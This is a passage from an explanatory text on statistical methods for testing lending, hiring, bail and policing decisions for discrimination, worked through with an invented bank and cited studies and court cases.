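Alvarez and Ruggieri also looked for women whom the bank seemed to favour. With 15 neighbours, the ordinary method found 45, almost as many as the 55 women the bank seemed to discriminate against, which supports the view that mismatched neighbours produced both figures. The adjusted comparator found none, but it was very unlikely to find any because the causal model only made women richer when it changed their sex to male.

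Even a correct average can give the wrong counterfactual for an individual. The simulation drew a separate salary penalty for each woman, averaging 15,000. An additive model, like the one that produced David, gives every woman the same adjustment and treats the rest of her penalty as part of her remainder. A woman who had lost only 6,000 would get a counterfactual whose salary was 9,000 too high.

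Alvarez and Ruggieri admit that testing for indirect discrimination in this way "sounds like a self-fulfilling prophecy" where bias is already known to exist. They reply that a bank can still justify using income and balances, for example to avoid lending to people who would go bankrupt. That is a fair answer about the law, but it does not help a tester choose between two causal models.

### If the assumed effects are smaller

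The tester who created David attributed the whole average difference between men and women to sex. Part of it may have other causes, such as the applicants' ages. The next table shows Anna's comparator if sex accounts for only part of the difference.

| Share of the assumed effects | Income | Years | Total | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42 | 6 | 54 | Approval |
| Half | 40 | 5 | 50 | Approval |
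| A quarter | 39 | 4.5 | 48 | Refusal |
| None | 38 | 4 | 46 | Refusal |

At half the assumed effects, the comparator has exactly the 50 points he needs. With anything less, the bank refuses him and the evidence of discrimination disappears. A tester can publish this threshold along with the verdict. People who disagree about exactly how much being a woman reduces income and time in the job in this labour market may still agree on whether the reductions are at least 2,000 and one year.

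Halving the effects also changes the other women's results. With the full effects, the bank would approve the comparator of every refused woman whose total is at least 42. With half the effects, that minimum rises to 46.

### Hidden causes and untestable equations

A hidden cause can distort the assumed effects. Suppose the invented bank had advertised to women in a region with low wages. Its female applicants would then earn less than its male applicants partly because of where they live, but in a model without a term for region, the whole difference would appear as an effect of sex. Alvarez and Ruggieri assume that no such cause is missing, an assumption they call "particularly deceitful" because it is hard to test. They leave it to the people who agree on the model to add whatever is missing.

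Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, offer a way to check how much a hidden cause could matter. Their law school example assumes that race affects both grades and test scores, and that grades affect test scores. If something unrecorded, such as private tuition, raises both, the model credits grades with some of its influence. When the relationships are not straight lines, the error can carry over into the recomputed test score. The check has four steps:

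1. Fit the model as if there were no hidden cause, and build a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to it.
2. Assume a hidden cause of a certain strength, expressed as a correlation between the remainders for grades and test scores.
3. Find the largest unfairness that a hidden cause up to that strength could produce.
4. Repeat with stronger correlations, and ask experts which ones are plausible.

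The tester has to assume the correlation because they generally cannot learn it from the records. Kilbertus and colleagues found that predictors built to be counterfactually fair lost less of their fairness than ordinary predictors, even when the hidden cause was strong. That is encouraging for system designers, but their method of reporting the worst case is more useful to a tester and would also suit Anna's claim.

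Some of the uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Kusner and colleagues point out that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. Suppose half of a bank's women earn 36,000 and half earn 40,000, while half of its men earn 40,000 and half earn 44,000. Being female may have cost each woman 4,000, or it may have cost the poorer women 8,000 and the others nothing. The records would be identical in both cases. Even an experiment that could change people's sex at birth would not separate the two explanations, because each person's income would still be observed for only one sex. A woman who earns 40,000 has a strong claim under the first explanation and none under the second.

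### Adjusting only some of the features

So far the tester has removed every effect of sex on Anna's record. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, remove only the effects that someone has judged unfair. A path is a chain of causes leading from the protected characteristic to the decision, such as sex → years in the job → loan decision. In the general method described in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), the tester works through the features in causal order, using the changed value of the characteristic along the chosen paths and the actual value everywhere else. If the tester chooses every path, the result is the same as in counterfactual fairness.

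Paths can overlap. Suppose each extra year in a job raises pay by 500. Of the 4,000 in income that Anna lost, 1,000 then came from her two missing years and 3,000 came by other routes, such as the occupations women enter. If *m* is a person's years in the job and *l* is their income, the corrections for an unfair effect on tenure alone are

$$m_{\text{fair}} = m - \theta, \qquad l_{\text{fair}} = l - \beta\theta$$

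where *θ* is the effect of being a woman on tenure, here −2, and *β* is the effect of a year's tenure on income, here 0.5. Anna's tenure rises to 6 and her income to 39.

| Effects the tester removes | Income | Years | Total | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 4 | 46 | Refusal |
| Effect on income by other routes | 41 | 4 | 49 | Refusal |
| Effect on tenure, and through it on income | 39 | 6 | 51 | Approval |
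| All | 42 | 6 | 54 | Approval |

The first row is the all-else-equal comparator and the last is David. For the rows in between, the verdict depends on which losses the tester considers unfair. The tester is again choosing a matching set, because treating a path as fair means leaving its effect in the comparison.

Chiappa and Gillam's method keeps the remainders particular to Anna, which some earlier methods would have discarded by replacing the affected features with averages. But separating the paths requires more knowledge than estimating their combined effect. If good health both keeps people in their jobs and raises their pay, a tester without health data may overestimate how much each year of tenure adds to income.

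Chiappa and Gillam, like Kusner and colleagues, use the Berkeley admissions case as an example of a fair path and accept the rejections that resulted from women's choice of departments. Kusner and colleagues reason that applicants controlled this choice, and that "free-will overrides whatever possible cultural background conditions" led to it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would dispute this because they regard such choices as part of what sex means.

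### FlipTest: pairing the groups without a causal model

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, avoid causal equations altogether. When there are equal numbers of women and men, their method gives each woman a different man as her counterpart and makes the average cost of the pairs as small as possible:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c\big(x_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the counterpart of woman *i*, and *c* is the penalty for pairing two people, which rises with the distance between them. Mathematicians call the solution an optimal transport map. Unlike a nearest-neighbour search, it must pair every man, so if the men as a group have longer tenure than the women, the women's counterparts will too.

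Who is paired with whom depends on the cost function as well as the data. In the earlier example, the women earn 36 or 40 thousand and the men earn 40 or 44. Black and colleagues square the distance. Pairing 36 with 40 and 40 with 44 then gives a total of 16 + 16 = 32, while pairing 36 with 44 and 40 with 40 gives 64 + 0 = 64, so the method selects the first pairing. Without squaring, both pairings total 8, and the method could select either.

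The next step is to collect the women whose decisions differ from their counterparts'. Black and colleagues call this group the flipset. It includes disadvantaged women, whom the model rejected while accepting their counterparts, and advantaged women, for whom the reverse is true. Because 120 men and 90 women got loans at the invented bank, the disadvantaged women outnumber the advantaged ones by exactly 30 under any one-to-one pairing. The cost function affects only who is in the flipset and how large it is.

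Examining the people whose outcomes differ from their counterparts' can reveal discrimination that approval rates hide. Black and colleagues tested a hiring model trained on artificial data about work experience and hair length, using a method meant to equalize hiring rates. The model hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women. Among 10,000 women, 715 were rejected while their male counterparts were hired, and the reverse was true for 1,215. Those 715 women tended to have shorter hair and more work experience than the average woman. The model had raised women's hiring rate by rewarding long hair.

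Black and colleagues used the law school data to compare the counterparts generated by their method, FlipTest, with those from the causal model of Kusner and colleagues. The decision-maker was a model that predicted whether a student would finish in the top half of the class, with race among its inputs. When Black applicants were replaced with their white counterparts, the prediction changed from unfavourable to favourable for 811 people with the causal model and 835 with FlipTest. Neither method found a change in the other direction. The totals are close, but FlipTest's group had higher grades and test scores than the causal model's. Agreement between the methods also does not show that either found the right counterparts.

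Black and colleagues treat a flipset as a reason to investigate further, not as proof that the protected characteristic caused a decision. They argue that a test that needs no causal link can catch some indirect discrimination that a causal test would miss. The counterparts are approximate, because the exact pairing changes drastically from one sample to another and Black and colleagues use a neural network to estimate a more stable one. When they mapped one group onto another drawn from the same population, ideally no results should have changed, but 167 changed in one direction and 148 in the other.

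A more serious problem is that the method carries over every difference between the groups, including those that the protected characteristic could not have caused. Black and colleagues found an example in Chicago police data on people at risk of involvement in a shooting. The white people with high recorded risk were all quite young, so the method paired some older Black people with younger white counterparts. The model being tested relied heavily on age and rated those counterparts as more dangerous, so it seemed to treat the older Black people favourably, although nobody's age depends on their race. A tester could require counterparts to be the same age, but deciding which features to treat this way requires judging what race can affect.

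## Comparing people who would turn out the same

A tester can also compare people who would turn out the same, without relying on a list of features as every comparator so far has. If Anna would repay a loan, her comparator is any man who would also repay, whatever his income or time in his job. The same applies to job applicants who would perform equally well and defendants who would be equally likely to reoffend. This comparator suits a test for indirect discrimination, because a lender can normally justify refusing people who won't repay but has more trouble justifying other refusals.

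### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned this idea into two conditions. Let T = 1 for a person who would repay and T = 0 for one who would default. Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate for the women and the men who would repay:

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid T{=}1, A{=}\text{woman}) = P(Y{=}1 \mid T{=}1, A{=}\text{man})$$

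Equalized odds requires the same approval rate for women and men who would repay, and the same approval rate for women and men who would default. Equal opportunity requires only the first. Wachter and colleagues called both measures bias preserving when the labels are a bank's own past approvals, but in this example the label is repayment.

Suppose 150 of the 200 women and 150 of the 200 men who apply to the invented bank would repay.

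| | Women approved | Men approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 81 of 150 (54%) | 105 of 150 (70%) | 16 points |
| Would default | 9 of 50 (18%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 12 points |
| Everyone | 90 of 200 (45%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 15 points |

The bank fails both conditions. Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Separation*, give a simple check for chance, which divides the gap by its standard error:

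$$z = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{150} + \frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{150}}} \approx 2.9$$

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about four times in a thousand. The 12-point gap among people who would default has a *z* of only 1.4, so it could easily be due to chance.

Yet the bank approved women and men with similar job tenure at equal rates. Here is one way to divide the people who would repay that fits all the totals:

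| Time in current job | Women who would repay, approved | Men who would repay, approved |
|---|---|---|
| Under five years | 27 of 90 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Five years or more | 54 of 60 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |

Among applicants who would repay, 60% of the women have short tenure, compared with a third of the men. For a woman who would repay but has short tenure, a tester who matches on tenure uses only short-tenure men as comparators, and the bank refuses most of them too. A tester who matches on repayment compares her with all the men who would repay, most of whom have long tenure and get loans.

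The totals also cast doubt on the tenure rule. The men have much longer tenure than the women but repay no more often. Either long tenure does little to predict repayment, or women are more likely to repay than men with the same tenure. In the division above, 78% of applicants with short tenure and 73% of those with long tenure would repay, yet the bank approves 25% of the first group and 75% of the second.

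Hardt and colleagues prefer their conditions to equal approval rates for two reasons. A bank could pass a test of equal approval rates by choosing reliable men and picking women carelessly. And a bank that predicted repayment perfectly would fail that test if one group repaid more often, though it would always satisfy equal opportunity. They add that their conditions make the bank bear the cost of predicting badly for one group, which gives it a reason to collect better information.

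Hardt and colleagues also present the conditions as a way to avoid the distance function that Dwork and colleagues needed. But the conditions use only decisions, outcomes and group membership, and Hardt and colleagues proved that no such measure can distinguish some situations that have the same statistics but different causes, even if people would judge their fairness differently. Their method for repairing an unfair score also uses a separate cut-off for each group. A bank that set different cut-offs for men and women would treat applicants differently because of their sex, which risks a claim of direct discrimination.

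### The outcome test

An older method, the outcome test, looks only at the people the bank approved. The economist Gary Becker argued that if a lender applies a single standard, borrowers from both groups should repay at the same rate, even if one group is less creditworthy overall. If the women who get loans repay more often than the men, the lender has probably held women to a higher standard. At the invented bank, 81 of the 90 approved women repay (90%), compared with 105 of the 120 approved men (87.5%), so the test suggests a higher standard for women. The evidence is weak, since three more defaults among the women would reverse the result.

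The test has a deeper flaw, which economists call infra-marginality. A lender's bar sets the lowest chance of repayment it will accept, but the repayment rate is an average over all borrowers, including those far above the bar. Jung and colleagues imagine white applicants who have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants who have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A lender that approves everyone with at least a 90% chance applies the same bar to both groups. Its Black borrowers still repay more often, so the outcome test wrongly suggests discrimination against them.

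In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) constructed a more troubling example about police searches. Officers search a driver if the chance of finding contraband is above a threshold, so here a lower threshold means harsher treatment.

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share searched | 71% | 64% |
| Searches that find contraband | 39% | 44% |
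| Bar in the first scenario | 30% | 35% |
| Bar in the second scenario | 30% | 25% |

The police discriminate against red drivers in the first scenario and blue drivers in the second, but their records are identical. In both, they search red drivers more often and with less success, which seems to show discrimination against red drivers. In the second scenario, the police need less suspicion to search blue drivers, but those drivers' chances of carrying contraband vary more. The police can therefore more easily pick out the guilty among them, which raises the success rate, and rule out the innocent, which lowers the search rate.

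Simoiu and colleagues responded with a threshold test, which estimates the bars and the spread of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice. Jung and colleagues object that the threshold test's results depend partly on the assumed form of the model.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, found that simple averages are often enough to test for discrimination. They count a result as discrimination only if a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. Suppose a lender does not hold women to a higher standard than men. If women are better risks overall, their approval rate will be at least as high as men's. If they are worse risks, the women who meet the standard will not repay more often than the men who do.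 So if women have both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate, the lender is holding them to a higher standard.

The proof requires that, as the chance of repaying increases, the share of women among applicants with that chance move in one direction only. The second police scenario breaks this condition because blue drivers are overrepresented at both ends of the risk scale. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in each of their datasets, which covered lending, law school admissions, bail and police searches. When they applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies, they found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

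The invented bank shows both signs, with approval rates of 45% against 60% and repayment rates among approved applicants of 90% against 87.5%. But its women and men repay equally often overall, so the assumption holds only if their chances of repaying have exactly the same distribution. The proof also requires that, within each sex, the lender favours applicants who are more likely to repay, and a bank that gives too much weight to tenure may not.

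### Matching on estimated risk

With detailed records, a tester can compare people who had the same chance of repaying when they applied. Equal opportunity instead compares people who later repay. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. In one group of 100 people, 50 have a 90% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. In another group of 100, 20 have a 90% chance and 80 have a 50% chance. The lender treats people with equal chances alike, but it approves 45 of the 70 expected repayers in the first group (64%) and only 18 of the 58 in the second (31%). It fails equal opportunity because a larger share of the second group's repayers had only a 50% chance when they applied.

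Jung and colleagues call their version of this comparison risk-adjusted regression. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's risk from all the recorded information, using the people whose outcomes are known.
2. Compare the decisions for people from different groups who have the same estimated risk.
3. Calculate how much an unrecorded factor could change the answer.

The second step fits the equation

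$$P(Y{=}1 \mid A, \mu) = \text{logit}^{-1}\big(\theta_A + g(\mu)\big)$$

where *μ* is the estimated risk, *g* is a curve that lets the decision depend on risk, and $\theta_A$ is the difference that remains between the groups. The function logit⁻¹ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

The tester uses race and sex in the first step too, but only to find the right comparators, not to decide who gets a loan. Jung and colleagues point out that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. A model that ignores sex would therefore overestimate women's risk and match them with men who are more likely to reoffend than they are.

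Tenure would affect this comparison only as far as it predicted repayment. The method therefore avoids included-variable bias without anyone having to set Ayres's caps. It still assumes that risk is the only legitimate reason for a decision. In New York, people from minority groups had about twice the odds of being frisked as white people with the same estimated risk, but the police might have had reasons to be stricter in some areas. When Jung and colleagues also controlled for precinct and type of location, the odds ratio stayed at 2.0 for Black people and fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic people.

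For the third step, they assumed that an unrecorded clue tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. The disparities shrank but did not disappear. They chose tripling after an experiment with their artificial data, in which they hid 20 recorded reasons for a stop, such as "fits description". There, allowing for a clue that strong gave a range that easily included the true disparity.

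A single figure can still hide differences between levels of risk. Among people with a low risk of carrying a weapon, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people, but among people with a high risk, they frisked Black people more often. Which group fared worse overall depends on how the tester averages over the levels of risk, and Jung and colleagues think American law has not settled how to do this.

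### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can count the 81 women and 105 men who were approved and repaid, but not the 150 of each who would have repaid if approved. Equal opportunity depends on those totals. If only 116 of the women would have repaid, the bank approved 70% of them, and the gap with men disappears. Risk-adjusted regression fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that refused applicants would have done as well as approved ones with the same records. That assumption fails if loan officers acted on signs of risk that aren't in the records.

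Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found a way to estimate the missing totals. They studied the judges in New York City who decide which defendants to release before trial. These judges are supposed to release most people while limiting misconduct, which the study defined as missing a court date or being rearrested. The courts assign judges to shifts by rotation, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants if they work in the same courtroom at similar times. The method has four steps:

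1. For each judge, calculate the share of Black defendants released and the misconduct rate among them, and do the same for white defendants.
2. Plot the misconduct rate against the release rate. It tends to rise, because lenient judges release riskier people.
3. Extend the line to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The misconduct rate at that point is an estimate for all defendants of that race, including those whom real judges detained.
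4. Use these estimates to calculate how often judges released white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

The last step is the same division as 81 by 150, with the lenient judges supplying the 150.

The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants in the same courts and periods. The estimates depended somewhat on how Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from the data.

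| Type of line | White misconduct | Black misconduct | Release gap among comparable defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Flexible local fit | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

So between 62% and 79% of the gap remained in comparisons between people who would have behaved alike. Each figure in the last column is a weighted average of two gaps, one among defendants with the potential for misconduct and one among those without it. At the invented bank, the same calculation gives 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 12 = 15 points, which is the whole gap because women and men there are equally likely to repay.

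The result is fairly robust. With the flexible fit, the disparity would disappear only if the Black misconduct rate were 51.6%. That is 17 points above the white rate, nearly twice the estimated gap in misconduct rates. Arnold and colleagues also calculated limits without extrapolating, by assuming first that no detained defendant would have committed misconduct and then that all of them would have. At a release rate of 90%, those limits put the disparity between 4 and 7 points. Controlling for criminal history and type of charge would have reduced the estimated disparity from 4.2 points to 3.5, another example of included-variable bias.

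The approach needs many decision-makers who differ in leniency and receive cases roughly at random. Anna's bank has one formula, so it has no lenient officer to learn from, though it could lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. A tester can still examine an algorithm if human decisions supply the missing outcomes. In the related paper *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) showed that a tester needs four quantities: the average qualification of white and of Black people, and how closely the algorithm's recommendations follow qualification within each group.

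### Outcomes that are themselves biased

Even a complete record can track the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs, so a tester who matched people on cost would have found little wrong. But the Black patients were considerably sicker, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers and the software's developer then reduced the measured bias by 84% with a version that predicted a combination of health and cost.

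Pretrial misconduct has a similar weakness as a measure. Arnold and colleagues warn that police may watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, so the same behaviour leads to more arrests there. Their method would then compare a Black defendant with a white defendant who behaves worse, and would probably understate the disparity. Their main finding held under other definitions of misconduct, but they took the effects of policing as given. A finding of zero disparity would therefore mean only that the judges added none.

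Repayment is a better measure than either, since a missed payment is much less a matter of opinion. But repayment can still depend on how the lender behaves. If a bank charges women higher interest, more of them will default, and a tester who attributes those defaults to the women rather than to the interest rate will make the bank look fairer than it is.

### Recent attempts to define comparators by merit

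Some recent methods replace the recorded outcome with a judgment of merit. Xi and colleagues rely on people's answers to a question such as which of two candidates is better, because people usually find such comparisons easier and answer them more consistently than they give ratings. The tester then checks how often the software agrees, separately for each combination of groups. If the judges at the invented bank always recognized who would repay, the results for pairs of one repayer and one defaulter would be these:

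| | Defaulter is a woman | Defaulter is a man |
|---|---|---|
| **Repayer is a woman** | 44% | 38% |
| **Repayer is a man** | 57% | 49% |

Each figure is the chance that the bank approves the repayer and refuses the defaulter. Half of the combinations pair people from different groups, and Shah's study of defendants had no such pairs. Xi and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no decisions, all four figures are equal exactly when the software satisfies equalized odds. For the same statistical power, a tester needs about twice as many pairs as they would need labelled individuals. Any bias in the judges' answers also affects the test, so judges who undervalue women's careers would make the bank look fair.

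Rahman and colleagues, who match people on a prediction from a few "fair" features, also offer a version of their measure based on equal opportunity, which compares predictions only for people who had the outcome in question. For the COMPAS data on reoffending, the one fair feature was the number of earlier offences. When they trained a model to favour this measure, the ratio between the groups' predictions was 0.83, where 1 is parity, and accuracy was 94%. But their ordinary model was 97% accurate, against 68% for Shah's model of COMPAS defendants, which suggests that its inputs may have revealed the outcome. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy a fairer model would lose when the outcome is really unknown.

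The most ambitious proposal is a statistical estimate of what people deserve. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, define the desert decision as the one a person merits by their actions, efforts or abilities. Nobody observes it, so they infer it under three assumptions:

1. Among people with the same other features, what they deserve does not depend on race or sex.
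2. Unfairness runs one way. Decision-makers never favour undeserving people in the disadvantaged group or refuse deserving people in the advantaged one.
3. Some recorded feature helps to predict what people deserve but does not affect how unfairly decision-makers treat them.

Let the feature in the third assumption be the quality of a résumé, *z*, which is either weak or strong. If $\tau_z$ is the share of candidates who deserve an interview, *α* is the share of deserving women whom employers overlook, and *β* is the share of undeserving men whom they invite, then

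$$\text{women's rate} = \tau_z(1-\alpha), \qquad \text{men's rate} = \beta + \tau_z(1-\beta)$$

With two levels of résumé quality, this gives four equations and four unknowns. Suppose employers invite 30% of women with weak résumés and 45% of women with strong ones, compared with 46% of men with weak résumés and 64% of men with strong ones. The only solution is that 40% of the weak candidates and 60% of the strong ones deserve an interview, and that employers overlook a quarter of the deserving women and invite a tenth of the undeserving men.

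Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the 4,870 résumés from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. They estimated that 1.6% of the decisions were undeserved, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.4%. Most of the unfairness was discrimination against Black applicants. The estimated share of deserving Black candidates whom employers overlooked was close to zero for many kinds of résumé, but about 60% for a cluster of 100 to 200 résumés, nearly all for sales representative jobs.

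The 1.6% adds almost nothing to what the experiment had already shown. Half the résumés carried each kind of name at random, so under these assumptions the share of wrong decisions must be half of the 3.2-point gap in callbacks. The new information is how those decisions divide between discrimination and favouritism and between kinds of job, and this depends heavily on the assumptions. Putting the four overall callback rates (6.2% and 6.7% for Black names, 8.5% and 10.8% for white names) into the equations gives a *β* of about −20%, which is impossible. This may be due to chance, because quality had so little effect on callbacks for Black names. Zhang and colleagues let the rates vary with the other details of a résumé and keep every estimate between 0 and 1, which rules out impossible values but does not show that the assumptions are true. In their simulations, when the second assumption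 failed for 10% of the people it covers, the 95% confidence interval contained the true answer only about 84% of the time.

The first assumption also means that the tester must again choose which characteristics to match on. Zhang and colleagues support the assumption with the all-else-equal question from *Carson*. If the tester of Anna's bank matches on both income and tenure, the test will show no unfairness, and by its standard Anna will deserve her refusal.

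## Choosing the groups to compare

When a complaint concerns a rule's effect on a group, the comparator is another group, and the tester compares the two groups' success rates. The tester must decide whom to count and which group to use as the benchmark. Either decision can change the verdict, even if everyone agrees on the records and on which features must match.

### The pool

The pool is the set of people whose outcomes the tester uses to calculate success rates. The obvious pool is everyone who applied. At the invented bank, that means 200 women and 200 men. The bank approved 45% of the women and 60% of the men, so the women's approval rate is 0.75 times the men's.

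A narrower pool contains only qualified applicants. This makes sense if many applicants have no chance of success. A hospital hiring surgeons, for example, need not count applicants without medical degrees. But the definition of "qualified" can include the rule in dispute. If a tester counts only applicants with at least five years in their jobs, the bank approves 75% of both sexes, and the comparison no longer shows the effect of the tenure rule. If the tester instead counts only applicants who would repay, the approval rates are 54% and 70%, a ratio of 0.77.

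In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the racial make-up of a skilled workforce should be compared with that of the people qualified for the skilled jobs. Non-white workers held most of the unskilled jobs at Alaskan salmon canneries, and white workers held most of the skilled ones. The Court rejected a comparison between the two workforces because few people on the canning line were candidates for jobs as accountants or boat captains.

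The boundary of the local labour market can decide a case. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a suburban district near St Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black. Black people made up 15.4% of the area's teachers with the city of St Louis included and 5.7% without it. A district that ignored race would have hired about 62 Black teachers from the larger pool or 23 from the smaller one. The shortfall is 6.5 standard deviations with the city, far more than chance could explain, but only 1.7 without it. The city was trying to keep its teaching staff half Black, which may have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to choose the pool.

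A rule can also stop people from applying. Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted those national figures in place of data on applicants, reasoning that people who know they are too small may not apply.

Suppose the invented bank advertises how it counts tenure, and another 80 women with under five years in their jobs decide not to apply. At the 25% approval rate for short tenure, the bank would have approved 20 of them. Including them lowers the women's approval rate to 110 of 280, or 39%, and the ratio to 0.65. The bank has no record of these women, so the tester would have to use a survey or population data to estimate how many women, and how many men, stayed away. Those estimates are difficult to make,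 but if the test covers only applicants, a lender can improve its result by discouraging the people it would have refused.

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a claim that an admissions policy targets a racial group requires harm relative to that group's share of the applicant pool, according to a newsletter from the civil rights organization PRRAC (2026). The case concerns selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. They choose pupils by lottery from those with high enough test scores, and pupils at affluent schools need higher scores to enter. A parents' group says the policy targets Asian American children. Lower courts ruled against the group because Asian American pupils made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied.

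The parents argue that under this benchmark a government could set racial targets, meet them and escape any inquiry into its motives, as ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports. Suppose a group makes up 30% of applicants and its share of places falls from 50% to 35% after a policy change. Its share of places is still higher than its share of applicants, but much lower than before. The comparison with the past is relevant to the parents' claim of intentional discrimination, which is about why officials changed the policy. It is less useful for measuring whether the new policy is unfair, because it assumes that the old one was fair.

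### The reference group

With only two groups, each is the other's comparator. With three or more, the tester has to choose a reference group for the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group being tested}}{\text{selection rate of the reference group}}$$

Suppose an employer selects 60%, 50% and 45% of the applicants from three groups of equal size.

| Reference for the 45% group | Reference rate | Impact ratio |
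|---|---|---|
| Group with the highest rate | 60% | 0.75 |
| Other two groups combined | 55% | 0.82 |
| All applicants, including the group itself | 51.7% | 0.87 |
| Middle group | 50% | 0.90 |

Under the four-fifths guideline they adopted in 1978, US federal agencies generally treated a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the lowest group's rate is 0.75 of the highest group's, which is below that threshold. A tester who compared the lowest group with the other two groups combined would get 0.82 and report no problem.

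New York City's Local Law 144, which requires annual independent audits of automated hiring tools, also uses the category with the highest selection rate as the reference. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each category that scores above the median, then divides each share by the highest one. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Employers must publish the ratios, but the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the penalties for breaking the law at up to 1,500 dollars per violation per day. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors judged the city's enforcement ineffective.

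Comparing each group with the one that has the highest rate prevents one disadvantaged group's low rate from masking the harm to another. If the three rates were 60%, 45% and 45%, each of the lower groups would have a ratio of 0.86 against the other two combined, because the benchmark would include the other disadvantaged group. Both would have a ratio of 0.75 against the highest group. A combined benchmark also depends on the sizes of the groups. If the 50% group in the original example were nine times as large as the 60% group, their combined rate would be 51%, and the ratio for the lowest group would rise to 0.88 with no change in how the employer treated anyone.

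A ratio also depends on whether the tester counts successes or failures. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, which looks harmless, but the tool rejects the second group at five times the rate of the first (10% versus 2%). Reporting both ratios is safer.

Combining people into one protected group can hide harm to some of them. Suppose a tool selects 50% of applicants under 40. It selects 60% of those aged 40 to 54 and 40% of those over 54. If the two older groups are the same size, their combined rate is 50%, and comparing them with applicants under 40 shows no gap. American appeals courts disagree about whether the oldest workers can bring a claim. The Third Circuit allowed one for workers over 50 in *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), while several other circuits have required a comparison that treats everyone aged 40 or over as one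 group.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose a standard statistic for group claims in Europe. Demographic disparity exists when a group makes up a larger share of the people refused than of the people approved:

$$D = P(\text{woman} \mid \text{refused}) - P(\text{woman} \mid \text{approved})$$

Conditional demographic disparity is the same difference among people with the same value of some legitimate feature *Z*:

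$$D(z) = P(\text{woman} \mid \text{refused}, Z{=}z) - P(\text{woman} \mid \text{approved}, Z{=}z)$$

At the invented bank, the results with and without job tenure as that feature are these:

| Time in current job | Women among the refused | Women among the approved | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 110 of 190 (57.9%) | 90 of 210 (42.9%) | 15.0 points |
| Under five years | 90 of 135 (66.7%) | 30 of 45 (66.7%) | 0 |
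| Five years or more | 20 of 55 (36.4%) | 60 of 165 (36.4%) | 0 |

The disparity is zero exactly when women and men have the same approval rate, so this statistic and the conditional gap in approval rates always agree on whether there is a difference. They can disagree greatly about its size. If *π* is the group's share of the pool, *p* is the overall approval rate, and $s_o$ and $s_g$ are the approval rates of the others and of the group, then

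$$D = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{p(1-p)}\,(s_o - s_g)$$

Women are half the bank's applicants and the bank approves about half of all applicants, so the fraction is almost exactly 1 and *D* is close to the 15-point gap in approval rates. Suppose instead that 10 of a lender's 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the lender approves 2 of them and 495 of the other 990. The gap in approval rates is 30 points, but the minority makes up 1.6% of the refused and 0.4% of the approved, so *D* is only 1.2 points. A tester who used the same threshold for *D* for every group would therefore overlook severe treatment of small groups.

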